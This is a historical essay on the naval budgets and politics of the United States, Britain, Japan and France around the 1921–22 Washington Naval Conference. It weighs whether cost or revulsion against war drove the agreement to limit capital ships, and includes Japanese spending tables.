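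Farmers also complained about freight costs. A fruit company in Florida told its senator that growers were paying 304 per cent more in rail freight than in 1917–18. Much of the increase came from shipping more fruit, but the charge per box had still risen by 67 per cent, from 61 cents to $1.02. The company wanted lower freight rates rather than naval cuts, so its letter is evidence of the pressure on farm-state members but does not show that farmers blamed the Navy.

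Some petitioners connected military spending with disarmament. In August 1921, a women's political club in Williston, North Dakota, objected to any further increase in military and naval spending and asked for a disarmament conference (Congressional Record, 1921). Harding's government had already approached the other powers by then, so this petition cannot have influenced the naval Act. But it came from a farming state far from any naval shipyard, where voters would help pay for the programme and gain little from it.

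The navy also had to compete with other programmes for money. On the day in June when Butler was arguing over $25,000, senators were considering one bill to help the states care for mothers and infants and another to pay for rural roads. Members could show their constituents the roads they had voted for, but those constituents were unlikely ever to see a battlecruiser.

The government's debts strengthened the case for cutting spending, but Congress could still fund the Navy and remain solvent. The Treasury still ran a surplus in 1921–22, even after repaying some of its debt. Members were choosing among warships, lower taxes, debt repayment and domestic spending, much as Hensley had said in 1913 that they should.

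Doubts about the battleship are harder to connect to the vote. The House accepted a Bureau of Aeronautics for the Navy, but 123 members opposed it, and others could favour aircraft without wanting to give up capital ships. In the most famous demonstration of the battleship's vulnerability, American bombers sank the *Ostfriesland*, a former German battleship, in a test off Virginia on 21 July, nine days after the bill became law. Congress had also heard before that a cheaper weapon might replace the battleship. Hensley had suggested building submarines instead while the United States was still neutral in the war.

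Both sides used fear of war as an argument. Borah had once thought that weakness would invite attack, and Daniels still thought so in 1920. Kitchin had warned that a large programme would make other countries arm. Japan was the most likely opponent. Some West Coast senators had supported the programme in 1916 mainly because of Japan, and in the summer of 1921 Seattle's city council and veterans in Washington State were protesting against Japanese immigration. A senator from that region who voted to negotiate with Japan could still want to finish the ships in case the talks failed.

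### Harding's position

Harding wanted to cut spending and was willing to negotiate, but he did not want Congress to decide when or how. In April Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House, told members that the president wanted them to take no step towards disarmament until other countries could not misunderstand America's motives. The whole plan might fail, he said, if the government handled it badly. The House then voted down the disarmament proposals, and the Senate committee followed Harding's wishes a few days later.

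By the end of June Harding had stopped resisting. He wrote to Mondell that he was "vastly more concerned" about a favourable attitude in Congress than about the wording, as reported in a cable in Papers Past. The House adopted Borah's amendment the same afternoon. The Senate had already backed it unanimously, so Harding had little to gain by opposing it, and the letter allowed him to accept a request from Congress without admitting that Congress had forced him to.

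The wording mattered because the Constitution gives the president the power to negotiate. The same issue arose that spring in the Senate debate on a separate peace with Germany, when Gilbert Hitchcock, a Democrat, complained that Congress was trying to dictate the terms of a treaty. Borah's amendment avoided the problem by requesting talks instead of ordering them. President Profiles' *Warren G Harding Domestic and foreign affairs* describes some congressional leaders as wanting to reduce the presidency to "a cipher", which may help explain why Harding was so protective of his role.

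Harding genuinely wanted to save money. He had called for the orderly repayment of war debts and for a new budget system, which Congress gave him in the Budget and Accounting Act of June 1921. Because he was trying to control the whole budget, he had good reason to want lower naval spending, provided that Britain and Japan reduced theirs as well.

Harding acted before Borah's request for talks on naval building became law. The State Department sounded out the other powers on 8 July, two days after the Senate approved the final bill and four days before it was enacted. Harding also went well beyond the request by including France and Italy and by adding to the agenda the disputes in the Pacific and the Far East that made countries want navies. In his formal invitation, in the collection of The American Presidency Project, he wrote of removing sources of controversy and left the governments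 to settle the exact subjects.

Borah's influence is therefore difficult to judge. He made it harder for Harding to delay, and the votes showed that the Senate would probably welcome a naval agreement. Wilson had not been able to count on such support for the Treaty of Versailles. But the invitation to four powers and the plan to scrap ships were the administration's own ideas.

### Did Hughes give up ships that Congress would not have finished?

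If Congress was unlikely to pay for the rest of the programme, Hughes was offering to scrap ships that the United States might never have had. Suppose Congress would have completed the nine unfinished battleships but abandoned the six battlecruisers. The Americans would then have given up nine ships under the offer, while a cautious admiral in London or Tokyo would have counted fifteen. Britain and Japan would have given something up in exchange for the other six, which Congress would have cancelled anyway.

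Harding and Hughes encouraged the larger count by telling the conference that the country had already spent $330 million. This showed other governments the size of the sacrifice, but finishing the ships would not have recovered the money. The important figure for the American budget was the $220 million to $660 million that Congress had not yet provided. Hughes spared Congress that expense by scrapping the ships, and he obtained concessions from other governments in return.

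Some evidence suggests that Hughes took account of Congress's reluctance. The clearest example is the American promise not to strengthen bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest, Hughes gave up little by making this promise because he did not expect Congress to pay for the bases. But the United States had not begun building them, and Congress might have refused to fund new bases while still paying to finish a battleship that was four-fifths complete.

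The votes of 1921 are evidence against the stronger claim that the fleet was a bluff, because Congress complained about the cost but still paid. When Hughes spoke on 12 November, the Navy had money until the end of the following June, so building would have continued throughout the conference. The main doubt was whether Congress would fund the ships in the years after that. This doubt was greatest for the battlecruisers, at least two of which were far from finished, and smallest for the battleships that were nearly ready.

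Hughes's method of comparing the fleets also made future votes in Congress less important, because it counted only work that the Americans had already paid for and could point to in the shipyards. If he had claimed credit for sixteen completed ships, the other delegations could have asked whether Congress would fund their completion.

The treaty would also have been attractive to him if Congress had been willing to pay for the programme. If the United States and Japan had both completed their plans, they would have had equal numbers of new ships, whereas the treaty held Japan to three-fifths of American tonnage. As long as Japan could have afforded its own programme, the United States therefore did better against Japan by agreeing to stop than by finishing every ship.

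The British knew that Congress had doubts. On 30 May, Joseph Kenworthy, a Liberal member of the House of Commons, asked David Lloyd George about the Senate's unanimous vote (Hansard, 1921). He wanted the government to stop spending on new warships until the result was clear. Lloyd George replied that he had followed the proceedings but had not yet received an invitation. In August, after the invitation had come, the Commons still voted money for four capital ships.

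The British had good reasons to plan for the whole American fleet. If Britain waited for Congress to act and guessed wrong, it would need about three years to catch up. The Admiralty assumed that the Americans would finish their ships when it warned that the Royal Navy would fall behind. Ministers also feared helping the big-navy party in Congress, which implied that American opinion was unsettled and that a decision in London might sway it.

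Congress was reluctant to spend money on a race that diplomacy might prevent, but a failed conference would probably have given Butler and his allies a strong argument for finishing the fleet. The Senate had voted unanimously for talks a few days after voting by almost two to one for a larger Navy. Hughes could tell Americans that the treaty would save money, while foreign governments still had to take seriously the ships the United States would build without one.

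Later shipbuilding figures make Congress look less willing to pay, but they are not a fair test. A U.S. Senate document repeats a senator's 1930 count, in which the other four signatories of the treaty had built or authorised 400 naval vessels since 1922 and the United States 11. The senator was complaining about American weakness, and he counted submarines and cruisers equally. The United States also had many destroyers left over from the war and was relying on other countries' restraint. Without the treaty, Congress would have faced a different choice in 1922, with Japanese battleships under construction and several American ones almost ready for sea.

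## How much of Japan's budget did the eight-eight fleet take?

The capital ships of the eight-eight fleet took less than a quarter of the Japanese government's general budget in 1921–22. The navy as a whole took 32 per cent, up from 14 per cent in 1915–16, but it also had to pay its crews, run its existing ships and build cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The budget allowed about ¥357 million, or 23 per cent of the total, for the navy's exceptional spending, which included all new ships. Japan could probably have paid for the capital ships for several more years, but it would have struggled to finish the fleet on time and then maintain it.

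### From a naval aim to a funded programme

In 1907 the Japanese government adopted a defence policy that set the navy a goal of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, the forerunners of the battlecruiser, but did not provide the money to build them. The navy spent ¥72 million that year, 12 per cent of the general account, the main budget for government departments. These figures come from the settled accounts in the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *戦前期主要統計*, a collection of pre-war statistics.

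The navy tried again in 1910, as Hirano (平野) recounts in *第二次桂内閣における海軍拡張計画*. The naval staff wanted many new ships quickly, while the navy minister, Saitō Makoto, wanted a plan the government could afford. The plan they agreed on still cost more than ¥400 million, equal to about 70 per cent of general-account spending that year. The prime minister, Katsura Tarō, was cutting expenditure and persuaded Saitō to move part of the plan into an existing programme. The cabinet would promise to carry out the rest later, without fixing a sum or timetable.

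During the First World War, rising tax revenue made a larger fleet possible, but ships were also going out of date faster. According to Old Tokyo, a local-history website, naval planners decided to count the *Nagato* as the first ship of a new series and began to write off the older ones. That left plans for four modern battleships and four battlecruisers. In 1920 the government persuaded a reluctant Diet to pay for eight more ships, four of them with 18-inch guns, and to complete the whole fleet by 1927. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, dates the vote to July 1920, after the wartime boom had ended.

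According to the *Directory and Chronicle 1921* (1921), a reference book, the government planned ¥863 million of extraordinary naval spending, spread over the years to 1927, and ¥486 million for the army over fourteen years to 1933. To raise the money, it increased taxes on income and liquor and temporarily stopped paying into the fund for reducing the national debt.

Spread over eight financial years, ¥863 million is about ¥108 million a year, or 7 per cent of the 1921–22 budget. The total probably excluded ships that the Diet had approved earlier, because the navy's exceptional spending was already more than three times that yearly amount. At the British price of about ¥76 million each, the eight additional ships would have cost about ¥610 million. The rest could have paid for smaller warships and dockyards.

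Japan would have had to keep paying for new ships after the instalments were due to end in 1927. Katō, the navy minister, described the planned fleet as sixteen ships "not over eight years old". To keep sixteen ships below that age, Japan would have had to complete two new ones every year for as long as it kept the policy. At British prices, these would have cost about ¥150 million a year, excluding sailors' pay, or almost 12 per cent of the government's ordinary revenue in 1921–22.

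### The navy's share, year by year

The Ministry of Finance's settled accounts record what each department actually spent in the financial year, which began on 1 April. The last column shows how many capital ships with 16-inch guns were under construction for at least six months of each year. Its figures come from Ono's (小野) *第1次大戦・シベリア出兵の戦費と大正期の軍事支出*, a study of Japanese military spending between 1914 and 1925.

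| Financial year | Navy (¥ million) | Army (¥ million) | Total spending (¥ million) | Navy's share | Army and navy's share | New 16-inch-gun ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–15 | 83 | 88 | 648 | 13% | 26% | 0 |
| 1915–16 | 84 | 98 | 583 | 14% | 31% | 0 |
| 1916–17 | 117 | 95 | 591 | 20% | 36% | 0 |
| 1917–18 | 162 | 123 | 735 | 22% | 39% | 1 |
| 1918–19 | 216 | 152 | 1,017 | 21% | 36% | 2 |
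| 1919–20 | 316 | 220 | 1,172 | 27% | 46% | 2 |
| 1920–21 | 403 | 247 | 1,360 | 30% | 48% | 4 |
| 1921–22 | 484 | 247 | 1,490 | 32% | 49% | 5 |

Between 1915–16 and 1921–22, annual government spending rose by ¥907 million, of which the navy accounted for ¥399 million, or 44 per cent. The National Interest gives naval spending as ¥85.0 million in 1915 and ¥483.6 million in 1921. Its 1921 figure matches the settled accounts, and its 1915 figure is ¥0.6 million higher.

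### Why the sources disagree

Published figures differ mostly because some describe the cabinet's draft budget, some the version the Diet approved, and others what the departments spent.

| Figures for 1921–22 (¥ million) | Navy | Army | Total budget | Army and navy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 1920 (Lyttelton Times) | 493 | 263 | 1,562 | 48% |
| Budget (Ogawa) | 765 with army | – | 1,584 | 48% |
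| Budget, as reported by Dutch officials (Warshipsresearch) | 499 | 273 | – | 49% |
| Settled accounts (Ministry of Finance) | 484 | 247 | 1,490 | 49% |

The draft is from the Lyttelton Times (1920), a New Zealand newspaper. The Dutch figures appear in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget 1922-1923 reduced* (2022). The army and navy together spent about ¥35 million less than budgeted, but total spending was also under budget, so their share hardly changed.

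Sources conflict on whether the navy kept within its budget for 1920–21. A British intelligence report of March 1921, summarised in Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval budget 1921-1922 according to the Weekly Intelligence Summary* (2024), said that the navy had spent more that year than the Diet had allowed. The navy asked for another ¥16.3 million and a supplementary budget of ¥48 million. But the increase reported in the Lyttelton Times implies a budget of ¥441 million for 1920–21, and the accounts record only ¥403 million spent. The navy may have exceeded its budget for some items while work on others ran late, so underspending overall does not necessarily mean that it was being careful.

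Some contemporary figures were wrong. The Evening Post's *Japanese Budget* (1921) put the whole budget at ¥562 million, apparently dropping the first digit of ¥1,562 million. According to the *Directory and Chronicle*, the new programme would allow total naval spending of ¥160 million a year, but the navy had already passed that figure in 1917–18.

A more important disagreement was over what to count as the budget. In *大正十年度の豫算を讀む*, the public finance scholar Ogawa (小川, 1921) examined the claim that armaments took half of national spending and all tax revenue. On the general account, the claim was nearly right. The government had budgeted ¥765 million for the army and navy and expected ¥752 million in taxes. But Ogawa pointed out that Japan also had 36 special accounts, for the railways, colonies, state factories, universities and other activities.

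Adding all these accounts together would have counted some money twice. When the navy bought fuel from its own fuel works, for example, the purchase counted as spending in the general account and the cost of producing the fuel counted as spending in a special account. Ogawa removed such transfers and calculated total government spending of about ¥3 billion. The army and navy took a little over a quarter of that total, roughly the same as the railways, post, telegraph and telephones.

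Ogawa's figure is the better measure of how militarised the Japanese state was, but it makes the fleet look more affordable than it was. The railways were supposed to put their profits into building and improving lines, so the finance minister could not freely spend them on battleships. Money for the navy came mainly from the general account, where the navy competed with schools, roads and the army.

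### What drove the rise

Ono argues that naval spending followed the number of eight-eight ships under construction. The table broadly supports him, since spending rose as that number grew from one in 1917–18 to five in 1921–22. But the number of ships cannot explain the whole increase. Four capital ships were under construction in both 1914–15 and 1920–21, yet naval spending rose almost fivefold between those years. The later ships were considerably larger and had 16-inch guns instead of 14-inch ones, prices and wages had risen, and the navy was building smaller vessels as well.

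Running costs were also rising. The government budgeted ¥145 million for the navy's ordinary expenses in 1921–22, compared with ¥58 million spent in 1919–20. Some of the increase may have come from pay rises or changes in bookkeeping, because ordinary spending across the government jumped at the same time. Running costs would still have grown once the new ships entered service and needed crews, docks and repairs.

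Fuel was a particular problem. According to Ono, ships' running costs, mostly fuel, took between 4 and 10 per cent of the navy's general-account spending in peacetime. Such supplies took almost 30 per cent of the navy's money in the special account for the First World War and the Siberian expedition, when Japanese ships operated as far away as the Mediterranean. The eight-eight fleet might have to fight the Americans in the Pacific, so it could not count on staying close to its bases. Katō admitted that there was no prospect of paying for the fuel and shore facilities it would need, even though the Diet had begun to fund the ships.

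The army competed for money too, though less successfully. Its general-account spending levelled off at ¥247 million in 1920–21, while the navy's kept rising. But between April 1918 and March 1922 the army spent another ¥462 million from the special war account, mainly in Siberia. That sum would have bought six capital ships at the British price.

The general account therefore understates army spending. In 1920–21 the navy spent far more than the army from that account, ¥403 million compared with ¥247 million, but with the war account included the totals were much closer, at ¥452 million and ¥417 million. For 1921–22, including the war account lowers the navy's share of spending slightly, to 31 per cent, but raises the two services' combined share from 49 to 52 per cent.

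The government was financing the expedition largely with bonds, so bringing the troops home would have reduced Japan's borrowing rather than released an equal amount for the fleet. The government could then have borrowed for warships instead, or let the debt grow more slowly.

### Passing the 1921–22 budget

Hara Takashi's cabinet tried to avoid choosing between the fleet and its other plans. The 1920–21 budget funded railways, ports, roads, schools, land cultivation and forestry as well as defence. When Hara presented the next budget to members of the lower house in December 1920, he said its guiding policy was to increase national strength. The minister who presented the figures to the peers promised frugality, but the draft still gave the army and navy a combined ¥102 million more.

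This approach depended on the surpluses of the boom years. In 1919–20 the general account's revenue exceeded its spending by ¥155 million, without counting loans or money left over from earlier years. In 1920–21 spending exceeded revenue by ¥71 million, and in 1921–22 by ¥118 million. The government borrowed ¥53 million to cover the 1921–22 deficit and took the rest from its accumulated surplus.

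The Evening Post reported "a wail of protest" in January 1921 at a budget that gave half its money to the army and navy. The cabinet replied that the total was the lowest consistent with an efficient national defence.

In February Ozaki Yukio, a veteran member of the Diet, proposed that Japan seek an agreement with Britain and the United States to limit naval armaments. The lower house rejected his motion by 285 votes to 38. Hara's party, the Seiyūkai, had won a large majority the previous year. Its members had little reason to support a motion that criticised their own government's programme, so their votes are poor evidence that they thought Japan could afford the fleet.

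By 25 March, despite the slump, both houses had passed the budget without a formal vote, approving the largest naval budget in the country's history. They attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people were finding it harder to make a living, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921).

Some businessmen were more willing to attack the programme. In an interview reported in *Naval Policy*, a press cable, a trade association president named Muto warned that naval expansion would make the whole world Japan's enemy, as it had Germany's. He said Japan would spend half its national income on armaments, compared with a tenth in the United States. He must have meant a share of government spending, because Ono puts Japanese military spending in 1921 at 6 per cent of national output. Muto was speaking for himself, and shipbuilders and steelmakers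 stood to gain from naval orders, especially in a slump.

In the same cable Katō denied that Japan was competing with the United States, said that the eight-eight fleet was "not necessarily irreducible", and promised to cooperate if the powers held a conference. He said this four months before the American invitation, as the Diet was approving his funding. He may have been trying to reassure foreign readers, but he had publicly accepted that the number of ships was negotiable.

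### Could Japan have finished the fleet?

Katō's later complaint that national wealth had not kept up with naval spending was accurate. According to Ono, Japan's national output, in dollars at current prices, almost tripled, from $2.5 billion in 1913 to $7.2 billion in 1921. The navy's general-account spending had increased fivefold, while the government's ordinary revenue had grown no faster than output. The programme was Katō's own, which gave him good reason to play down the burden, so his admission carries more weight than the same complaint from a finance minister.

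Yet the accounts do not show a government about to run out of money. At the end of March 1922 it had a ¥576 million surplus in the general account. If the gap between revenue and spending had stayed at ¥118 million a year, the surplus would have lasted almost five years, until about a year before the final instalments for the fleet. Some of it was probably already set aside for delayed work. But the government could have borrowed more, because payments on the national debt took only 7.5 per cent of general-account spending in 1921–22, and the special accounts paid part of the interest.

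The gap would not have stayed the same, however. Japan had not begun work on half the sixteen ships by November 1921, and it would have had to build them while paying to run those already finished. Hara's other projects would have needed money in the same years. Completing the fleet by 1927 would therefore have required higher taxes, much more borrowing or an end to the cabinet's domestic plans. None of these was impossible, but the cabinet had not prepared for any of them.

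Slowing the programme was much easier. The navy could have laid down each new ship a year or two later without giving up its official aim, much as Katsura had postponed most of the 1910 plan. The government already had doubts before the Washington Conference opened. According to the New Zealand Times' *Japanese Finance* (1921), in late October 1921 it drafted a budget for the following year with 32 per cent for the navy, but admitted that it doubted whether it could raise the money. In November it reduced the navy's request. The finance minister insisted that this would not affect the eight-eight programme, but Dutch naval officers did not believe him.

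Although financial pressure had made the Japanese government look for savings, construction continued. The navy launched the battleship *Kaga* on 17 November and began building the battlecruiser *Atago* on 22 November, ten days after Hughes had made his proposal.

Japan would have found it harder to make a permanent cut alone. *The Road to the Washington Conference* identifies the eight-eight fleet and the 70 per cent ratio with the United States as major pillars of Japanese naval policy. If Japan had reduced its programme while the Americans completed theirs, it would have fallen further below that ratio. Ono concludes that Japan's position relative to the American fleet would have worsened even if it had finished all sixteen ships, and that it was unrealistic to race against an economy almost ten times as large. In 1921 the United States spent more than two and a half times as much as Japan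 on its navy, but this was less than 1 per cent of American output, while Japan's naval spending was more than 3 per cent of its own.

Without a treaty, the eight-eight fleet would most likely have been late and incomplete. Katō could have saved money by delaying his ships, but only an agreement could have limited the American ships they were supposed to match.

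## Was it the cost or revulsion against war that made limits acceptable?

Cost was the main reason the British and Japanese governments wanted to limit capital ships. In the United States, revulsion against war mattered about as much as cost, because peace campaigners helped push a reluctant president into negotiations. But governments accepted limits for these reasons only when they felt reasonably safe. France had lost more men than any of the three and was running large deficits, yet it feared Germany and refused to limit its army or submarines.

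### The peace campaigns of 1921

The best evidence that revulsion against war made limits acceptable comes from the United States. In late March 1921 the Women's World Disarmament Committee held mass meetings in fifteen states, according to *Disarmament*, a press cable. Senator Borah spoke at the Washington meeting, which adopted a resolution addressed to President Harding. American women had won the vote nationwide only the previous August, so politicians could not yet be sure how they would vote.

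Churches also campaigned for disarmament. In April the Quakers of Philadelphia asked all American Christians to press Harding for an international conference, according to *Quakers Ask Churches to Work for Disarmament* (1921) in The Witness, a Chicago church weekly. In June a committee brought Harding a petition from 20,503 Protestant, Catholic and Jewish clergymen, about one in six of the clergymen counted in the 1920 census. Harding replied that he favoured the principle but could not move swiftly because much depended on other governments, as the Star (Christchurch) reported in *Harding and Disarmament* (1921). About two weeks later the State Department approached the other powers.

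The Witness (1921) reported that by early November local church committees were organising in 21 cities, from Boston to Sacramento, and whole states were mobilising. They followed a programme drawn up by the Federal Council of Churches, which linked the main Protestant denominations. On 11 November the National Council of Women's *Resolutions by the Delgates of the Biennial Session* (1921) thanked Harding on behalf of ten million organised women. That number presumably came from affiliated societies' membership rolls, so it is a poor guide to how many women cared about naval limitation. Some women's groups were wary. The Daughters of the American Revolution lent their hall for the conference, but their president, Minor, urged members in *A Message from the President General* to take a "sane" approach to disarmament.

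Many campaigners believed that arms races caused wars. The British public came to accept that the naval race with Germany had helped bring about the war of 1914, according to *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (2014). The National WWII Museum notes that many people in the early 1920s feared a repeat of that race. This added a practical argument to the moral one, because even people who felt no particular horror of battleships could want to stop building them if they thought it would probably lead to another war.

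Campaigners soon took credit for the result. Five days after Hughes offered to scrap American ships, Finley wrote for the Federal Council of Churches that "the nation-wide insistent demand of the people" had made the policy possible (*John Huston Finley to Jane Addams, November 17, 1921*). But he was asking supporters to keep up the pressure, so he had good reason to tell them it was working.

Organised campaigning seems to have had less influence elsewhere. Marshall (1921) explained in October that the national sections of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had decided to ask their governments to support the conference (*Catherine Elizabeth Marshall to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom*), but by then the governments had already agreed to attend. In Japan the main campaigner was Ozaki Yukio, whose motion for a naval agreement the Diet had heavily defeated.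 *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) nevertheless credits his speeches and articles with persuading more politicians to call for talks.

### When the pressure for limits began

In Britain, the order of events favours the fiscal explanation. Ministers had already been trying to cut the naval budget for more than two years when American women held their disarmament meetings in March 1921.

American events are harder to interpret. The women's meetings took place two months before the Senate unanimously approved Borah's request for talks, and the clergy's petition reached Harding shortly before the House agreed. This timing fits the moral explanation. But revulsion against war should have been at least as strong in 1919, just after the war, so if it was the main cause, the request for talks should have come then. Instead, the United States spent 1919 and 1920 building the ships it had postponed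 during the war. Congress asked for talks only after the boom had ended and taxpayers had begun to complain.

Supporters of the moral explanation can reasonably reply that in 1919 people who wanted disarmament could hope for it through the League of Nations, whose covenant called for reducing armaments to the lowest level consistent with national safety. Fanning points out that Woodrow Wilson was more concerned with getting the League approved, and wanted a strong American navy to support it. Once the Senate rejected the League, a separate naval conference became the obvious alternative. The delay is therefore weaker evidence for the fiscal explanation than it first appears, though the slump still helps explain why so many members of Congress agreed with Borah.

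The timing in Japan is less decisive. The boom ended in 1920, but the cabinet kept building warships and did not begin to doubt that it could pay for them until the autumn of 1921, after it had accepted the invitation to Washington.

### What leaders said in private

Harding was not privately eager to disarm. The National Interest describes a White House dinner at which he discussed the coming conference with Henry Cabot Lodge, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Lodge found that Harding felt strongly about building the navy's six battlecruisers but thought he had to open with an offer that would satisfy the American public. Lodge expected Britain and Japan to refuse the offer and be blamed for it. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that the United States would go ahead with the naval race if the others would not agree.

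These remarks are evidence that revulsion against war was not Harding's own motive, but that he thought voters felt it. He wanted his battlecruisers, so he would not have offered to scrap them unless he expected some political benefit. He may not have expected to lose them, but he could not be sure that the other powers would refuse the offer.

According to Raza's *Reporting the Battle for Peace* (2022), the diary of Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, mentions two decisions in the negotiations that depended on public opinion. One was the form of the Four-Power Treaty, a separate agreement on the Pacific. The other was the rejection of a British request to adjust the naval ratio for differences in ship design. Both decisions concerned the terms of an agreement rather than whether to have one. They suggest that the Americans wanted a result they could explain easily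 at home, and 5:5:3 was much simpler than a ratio adjusted for ship design.

Money came up more often in British discussions. In December 1920 Lloyd George was worried about Britain's debts and feared that a naval race with the United States might lead to war, as the race with Germany had. Peace campaigners drew the same lesson from 1914, but he had not turned against navies. According to The National Interest, a speech by Harding about American sea power made Lloyd George so angry that he felt like ordering as many capital ships as the Admiralty could build.

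Japanese leaders had both financial and strategic reasons for accepting limits. Katō justified the treaty to his officers partly on financial grounds, but he also thought avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. Takahashi Korekiyo, the prime minister, told the Diet that the conference would allow lower military spending and "a little surplus for the future". Fanning adds a domestic motive for Takahashi's predecessor, Hara Takashi. Japan's constitution let the armed forces appeal directly to the emperor, bypassing the cabinet. Hara hoped a naval agreement would bring his cabinet closer to the admirals and make it harder for the army to interfere in foreign policy.

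None of these men is on record as wanting the treaty because warships were immoral. The surviving records may exaggerate how much more cost mattered than revulsion, since ministers in a finance committee naturally discuss finance, and a politician who had lost friends or sons in the war might not have mentioned it there. Still, if revulsion had been the main reason for the policy, ministers would probably have raised it when arguing with their own admirals. Instead they talked about debts, American resources and the danger of falling behind.

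### Which weapons the powers limited

A comparison of the main weapons discussed at Washington suggests that expense mattered more than moral objections.

| Weapon | Cost | Moral objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Very high | Part of a general dislike of armaments | Scrapping, a tonnage limit and a ten-year halt |
| Cruisers | Moderate | Few | Limit on size, none on total tonnage |
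| Submarines | Low | Strong, because of German attacks on shipping | No limit on tonnage, and rules of use that never took effect |
| Poison gas | Low | Strong | A ban that never took effect |

On a postcard of 5 December, the American Union Against Militarism (1921), a peace group, urged supporters to write to the American delegation's advisory committee, which had a subcommittee for reporting on public opinion. The Union wanted the conference to adopt Hughes's battleship plan in full, abolish submarines and outlaw poison gas. Campaigners got most of the first demand, which would also save the most money. The powers put new rules for submarines and a ban on gas into a separate treaty, which never took effect because France did not ratify it.

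Britain tried to abolish the submarine. *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* (Douglas, 1974) describes how Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, offered on 22 December to scrap the entire British submarine fleet of 80,000 tons if other countries did the same. He called submarine warfare murder and piracy. The British had an obvious interest in abolition, since they depended on imported food and had more surface warships than anyone else. But an appeal like Lee's should have succeeded if public revulsion was deciding what the powers would limit.

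The proposal to abolish submarines failed. The French delegate Albert Sarraut replied that they were a good defensive weapon for countries with few battleships. Japan's delegate, Hanihara Masanao, pointed out that they were effective and fairly cheap. Italy also refused. France often gets the blame, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that the Americans were also partly opposed to abolition, and could avoid saying so plainly because three other countries had already objected.

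At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, the United States had favoured abolishing submarines. By 1921 its naval officers were worried about Japan and thought that submarines could help defend American islands in the Pacific. Hughes read out a report from the delegation's advisory committee in favour of keeping them. According to Raza, Hughes used public opinion to justify this position, just as the British had used it to argue for abolition. A member of the committee later said in a talk published by the U.S. Naval Institute that the delegation had relied on it only a little.

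The fiscal explanation also does not easily account for the submarine debate. Before the conference, an American naval captain had proposed abolishing submarines, partly because countries would otherwise have to spend heavily on ships to hunt them. His superiors had both a moral and a financial reason to accept the idea, but their fear of Japan was stronger. The lack of a limit on cruisers also cost money. Douglas explains that Britain wanted no restrictions on these ships because it had to protect trade across a worldwide empire.

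The table is better evidence against the moral explanation than for the fiscal one. The powers kept the weapons that people hated most. They gave up the most expensive ships, but kept others that also cost money when they thought they needed them.

### France refused to disarm

Revulsion against war does not seem to have decided policy, because it would have made France the keenest to disarm, and France was not. France had lost about 1.4 million men, compared with roughly 750,000 from the United Kingdom, 116,000 from the United States and only a few hundred from Japan in its fighting against Germany. Debt does not seem to have decided policy either, because France was also borrowing heavily.

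French leaders resisted almost every limit. Aristide Briand, the prime minister, told the conference that France could not reduce its army while Germany remained a danger, and the powers made no agreement on land forces. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to defend France against a German attack, but the promise lapsed when the US Senate did not approve it. Without it, the French had to rely more heavily on their own army, regardless of their budget or their views on war.

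French naval policy fits the fiscal explanation more closely, because France gave way on capital ships, which it could least afford, and held out for cheaper submarines. It first demanded 3.5 tons of capital ships for every 5 allowed to Britain or the United States, then settled for half of that after Hughes appealed to Briand. But the French admiral at the conference insisted that any country wanting a submarine force needed at least 90,000 tons, as much as Hughes had offered the two largest navies.

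Debt therefore encouraged France to replace expensive weapons with cheap ones, but it did not make France want fewer weapons overall. No French official could dismiss the idea of a war with Germany. Britain, the United States and Japan might have behaved the same way if they had faced a comparable threat, but oceans separated them, the German fleet was gone, and none of them expected the others to invade. British officials could dismiss the idea of a war with America.

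### Britain and Germany before 1914

The naval race between Britain and Germany suggests that high cost alone does not explain why Britain accepted limits. Kaiser Wilhelm II's navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, obtained laws in 1898 and 1900 for a fleet of 38 battleships, as Gamble recounts. Britain replied with the *Dreadnought* and the ships that followed it. In 1913–14 the Royal Navy took about a quarter of British central government spending, while its provisional Estimates for 1922–23 came to about 9 per cent of expected revenue. On these figures, the navy was a lighter burden when Britain agreed to limits than it had been during the race with Germany.

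Britain and Germany had discussed naval limits before the war. In 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin, but Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which Britain would not do. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, suggested that both countries stop building for a year, but Germany was not interested. A shortage of money slowed the German naval programme without a treaty after 1912, when the army began to take priority.

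Before 1914 Britain had a small national debt and could still find new sources of revenue, as it did in the 1909 budget, which raised taxes to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. By 1921 both debt and taxes were much higher. The fiscal explanation can therefore still fit the comparison between prewar and postwar Britain if the government's remaining capacity to tax and borrow mattered more than the size of the naval budget.

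The Anglo-German quarrel was also different. Tirpitz had designed his fleet for use against Britain and, Gamble notes, secretly hoped to overtake the Royal Navy, so an agreement that kept Britain ahead would have defeated his purpose. Harding's government would settle for equality with Britain, and most British ministers could accept that from a country they did not expect to fight.

Public opinion had also changed. In 1909 many British newspapers and Conservatives demanded more battleships than the government had planned, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and they got all eight. In 1921 much of the popular press attacked the government for wanting to build even four. Peace campaigners would attribute this change to the war, while the Treasury could point to taxes. We can't tell from this comparison which was right, because the debt, the disappearance of the German fleet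 and the memory of the war all came at the same time.

### Can the two motives be separated?

Opponents of naval spending rarely tried to separate the cost of arms from revulsion against war. The *Announcement of Congress on Reduction of Armaments, April 1921* (1921), which invited churches to send delegates, quoted former president William Howard Taft's support for limits "in the interest of world peace and national economy". It also quoted Borah's calculation that five great powers had spent $16.4 billion on their armed forces in 1920, more than they had spent in total from 1900 to 1914. The comparison exaggerated the change, since prices had risen sharply and governments were still paying bills from the war. But Borah evidently thought people attending a peace congress would care about the total.

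The Quaker appeal of April came with a claim that 90 per cent of American government money went on war. Navy spending was less than a tenth of federal revenue, so the figure must have included the debt and other costs of past wars. Marshall reported that members of the women's league especially welcomed Harding's statement that arms spending burdened prosperity. Lord Northcliffe's newspapers were campaigning for economy, but he sounded like a peace campaigner. He wanted the money for battleships to go to research on cancer and other diseases.

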